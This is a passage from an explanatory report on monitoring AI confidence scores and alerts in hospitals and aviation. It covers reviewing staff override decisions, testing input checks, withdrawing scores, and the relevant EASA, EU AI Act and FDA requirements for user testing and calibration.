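Successful treatment can make an accurate risk score look wrong. If nurses give antibiotics early to patients who score 40%, some of those patients never meet the criteria for sepsis, and the observed rate falls below 40%. Staff also test patients with alerts more thoroughly than patients without, so they find more of the sepsis in the first group. Clinicians should review a sample of patients from both groups before anyone recalibrates the score.

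The override rate is hard to interpret until someone has reviewed the decisions behind it. Each month, clinicians could read 50 cases in which staff rejected the advice and 50 in which they accepted it, without knowing what happened to the patients. Reviewing only the rejections would miss automation bias, because the records show it as agreement. It would also miss cases in which staff followed only part of the advice, as often happened at Penda.

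A low rate of input flags may mean clean data or a broken check. To find out which, the hospital can send a fictitious patient with a temperature of 73 °C through the software every day and confirm that the error report appears. Pilots of the 737 MAX had no such confirmation that their alert for conflicting sensors worked.

When a trigger is met, a named person should have the authority to remove the score that day. The screen should then show "Confidence score withdrawn while we check it", not a blank space. The alert itself can stay if it is still correct as often as staff expect. A model update should also suspend the score until someone has checked it on local cases, even if the vendor reports improved accuracy.

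All of this depends on good records. Under EASA's objective EXP-09, developers should record what is needed to explain afterwards how the system behaved and interacted with the user. The data should show the nature, time and severity of each deviation from expected behaviour, the sequence of inputs and outputs around it, and trends over longer periods. For a confidence score, the record has to include what was on the operator's screen at the time, because a later recalculation may give a different figure.

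### What aviation authorities ask for

Issue 2 of EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper* (2024) covers systems that assist people or work with them. It shows developers what EASA is likely to ask before approving a system, but it is not definitive guidance. Objectives EXP-11 to EXP-19 concern what the user sees. They do not require an experiment, although some would be hard to meet without one.

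| Objective | What the developer should do | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-11 | Present explanations clearly and unambiguously | Users perceive and understand them during the task |
| EXP-12 | Make explanations relevant, so that users can judge whether a decision is appropriate | Users tell appropriate decisions from inappropriate ones |
| EXP-13, EXP-14 | Define the level of detail for the task, situation and user; let users adjust it where the system allows | Design documents |
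| EXP-15, EXP-16 | Define when explanations appear; offer more on request | Design documents and a working function |
| EXP-17 | Ensure that explanations are valid | Technical tests |
| EXP-18 | Include procedures for responding to the monitoring of the operating domain and of output confidence in training and instructions | Manuals and training material |
| EXP-19 | Inform users of unsafe operating conditions in time for them to act | Timed trials with users |

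EXP-18 is the objective most closely related to confidence scores and unfamiliar inputs. Monitoring the operating domain detects inputs outside the conditions for which the developers designed the system. The objective requires a procedure for each possible message, and a developer can meet that requirement with a page in a manual. To find out whether pilots will connect the message with the procedure, which the crew of Air France flight 447 never did, the developer has to test it in a simulator.

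Older certification rules for large aeroplanes already require a flight deck that limits crew errors and helps the crew manage those that still occur. EASA acknowledges that the European regulation for air traffic control has no equivalent requirement for developers to consider human factors when they design equipment. A controller's confidence display could therefore receive less scrutiny than a pilot's.

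EASA is now turning the concept paper into rules. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers assistance to people and human-AI teaming, but leaves generative AI for later. The public had three months to comment. A second proposal, planned for 2026, will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA was moving towards such requirements. In June, EASA also released a draft of Issue 3 of the concept paper, which extends it to advanced automation, where the user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026).

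Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that the proposal would require organisations to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records after launch. Systems could not keep learning while in use, and developers would have to introduce new versions through a controlled and documented process. Fixed versions suit confidence scores because a hospital or airline cannot check the calibration of a model that changes every day.

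The conference paper also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask developers whether the person can realistically do what is expected in normal and abnormal operations, and how the developers will detect falling performance and changes in the data. An acceptance test with time pressure and planted faults would be a good way to answer the first question, though the paper only offers the questions for discussion.

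### What the EU AI Act and the FDA ask for

The EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, three of which bear directly on these signals.

Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's accuracy, the circumstances that may reduce it, and how to interpret the output. A manufacturer can meet most of this with documents. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and override it. It does not specify an experiment, but the best evidence that nurses can interpret a score correctly is a test in which they do. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and as much resilience to errors and faults as possible, which technical tests can largely show. None of the three articles sets a minimum for calibration or for the share of wrong advice that operators must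 catch.

The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as triage of emergency patients, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). EASA says NPA 2025-07 is its response to the part of the Act that contains these articles, so they will reach pilots and controllers through separate aviation rules.

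In the United States, the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices explain the device's limits to users, validate its performance and plan how to monitor it after release. It also recommends evidence that intended users can understand and use the information, which is closer to a recommendation for user testing than anything in Articles 13 to 15. FDA guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from it has to satisfy the agency another way.

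The FDA's general guidance on testing devices with users, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), recommends testing at least 15 people from each user group. That is enough to discover most common misunderstandings. If a fifth of nurses would misread a label, a test with 15 nurses has a 96% chance of including at least one who would. But 15 nurses are too few for a precise estimate of how often nurses reject a wrong suggestion. If each were shown one, the margin of error would be 25 percentage points either way. A device can therefore pass a sound usability test before anyone has measured how often its confidence score helps nurses catch a mistake.
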